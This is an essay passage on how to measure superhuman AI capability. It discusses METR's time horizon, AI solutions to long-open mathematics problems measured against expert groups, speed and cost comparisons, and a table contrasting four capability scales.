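Measuring a long horizon takes a lot of work because people have to be timed doing the tasks first. Fifty year-long tasks, with three people attempting each one, would require 150 years of skilled labor. The results would also take a year to arrive, and if the recent pace held, the models' horizon would by then be about seven times as long. Testers can ask experts to estimate the times instead, but people are bad at predicting how long big projects will take.

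A working life is about 80,000 hours. If the trend continued, models would reach that horizon in three or four years, and METR could no longer time one person on anything longer. Testers could switch to the working time of teams, but a hundred people rarely finish a project a hundred times as fast as one, so 80,000 hours of a team's work doesn't represent the same difficulty as 80,000 hours of one person's.

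METR's scale measures a task by how long it takes people to finish, so it can't assign a value to a task that no human could finish. A mathematician who works on a problem for forty years and fails has shown only that it takes more than forty years. Testers could leave such tasks out, but then every machine that can do whatever people can do would get the same result, including superintelligent machines that can do much more.

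Human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty even for ordinary tasks. Copying out ten million digits by hand would take a person months but is trivial for a computer. On the Remote Labor Index, the time a project took a professional didn't predict whether an AI would succeed. The time horizon works as well as it does because METR's tasks are fairly similar in kind.

### Output compared with organisations

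Google DeepMind's definition of ASI compares a machine with tens of thousands of experts who have the technology of 2010, a contest nobody can stage. But testers can try the machine on a problem that a whole field has failed to solve for decades. They already know that a large group of experts could not solve it, so they only need to see whether the machine can.

Machines have now succeeded many times in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Besides the Riemann hypothesis, AI has solved the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the equations behind the forces inside atomic nuclei. Linford reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (2026) that physicists chosen by OpenAI endorsed the computer-checked version of that proof, but that OpenAI had not released the 1,147-page written version. Linford's *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*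 (2026) reports that a research system built on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing by the third day.

#### Choosing the problems

A list of machines' successes is a biased sample, because people hear about the problems that machines solved and not about those they failed to solve. A fair test would fix the list of problems beforehand and count the failures. The Clay Mathematics Institute made such a list in 2000, when it offered a million dollars for each of seven problems, before anyone knew which would suit a machine. Grigori Perelman had solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture, by 2003. As of early 2025, none of the other six had an accepted solution, from a person or a machine.

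It is harder to establish how much human effort the machines have beaten. Suppose that 200 mathematicians at a time worked on the Riemann hypothesis throughout its 167 years, which is probably an overestimate. They would have put in 33,400 years of work, about a ninth of the 300,000 that Google DeepMind's imaginary group of thirty thousand experts would put in over a decade. So even if a machine proved the hypothesis, that wouldn't establish that it could beat the group at that problem.

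A tester could get closer to the original comparison by training a model only on material from before 2011 and asking it for the discoveries that large fields made in the following decade, such as gene editing with CRISPR. Success would be striking, but failure would be hard to interpret because the model would have less text to learn from than today's models and could not run the biologists' experiments.

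#### Time and cost

Google DeepMind's definition also requires speed, which is easier to check. Anthropic used Fable 5.2 to build a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, according to Linford's *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (2026). Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had started a project with the same aim in 2024, with funding for five years. Five years is about 1,500 times as long as 30 hours, far more than the factor of ten in the definition. But Buzzard worked with a small group, not tens of thousands of experts, and both efforts translated a proof that Andrew Wiles had completed in the 1990s.

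The amount of output is a poor guide to the achievement behind it. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that within a week, Anthropic used Claude to cut the Riemann proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Someone reading a line a minute for eight hours a day could finish the new version in about five months, while the original would take almost a century. Both versions prove the same theorem, but by line count the better proof would be the lesser accomplishment.

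Cost is an even less stable measure. If an expert costs $200,000 a year, Google DeepMind's group would cost $60 billion. A machine that did the same work with $1 billion of computing would be 60 times cheaper. Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of a fixed AI task to fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. After six years, the same machine would be about 240,000 times cheaper than the experts but no more capable than it is today.

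The evidence is weakest on breadth. An ASI has to outperform experts in virtually every field, but most of the famous successes are in subjects where a computer can check the answer. On Hong's office tasks, even the best models did worse than a single employee.

### The four scales compared

Elo ratings and the ECI can extend past the human range without human comparisons, but their numbers mean little on their own. Scales based on hours of work or unsolved problems are much easier to understand, because people know what a month's work is. Because they rely on that familiarity, they can't extend beyond human experience.

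| Scale | Human reference needed | Type of scale | Reading in late 2026 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating in chess | None | Interval: differences predict results | A little over 3,600 for the best engines; 2,882 for the best human ever | Perfect play, with draws hiding differences well before that |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | None | Interval, as far as the statistical model fits | 174 for Fable 5.2 | The hardest tests that people can write and mark |
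| METR's time horizon | People who do the tasks and are timed | Ratio for hours, but not for capability | Perhaps eight working days to five working weeks, estimated from the ECI | The longest tasks that people can finish and testers can pay for |
| Output against organisations | The record of large groups of experts | Ordinal: the machine beats the group or doesn't | Ahead on several famous problems in mathematics, not across most fields | Problems that no human group could solve, which show that a machine is ahead but not by how much |
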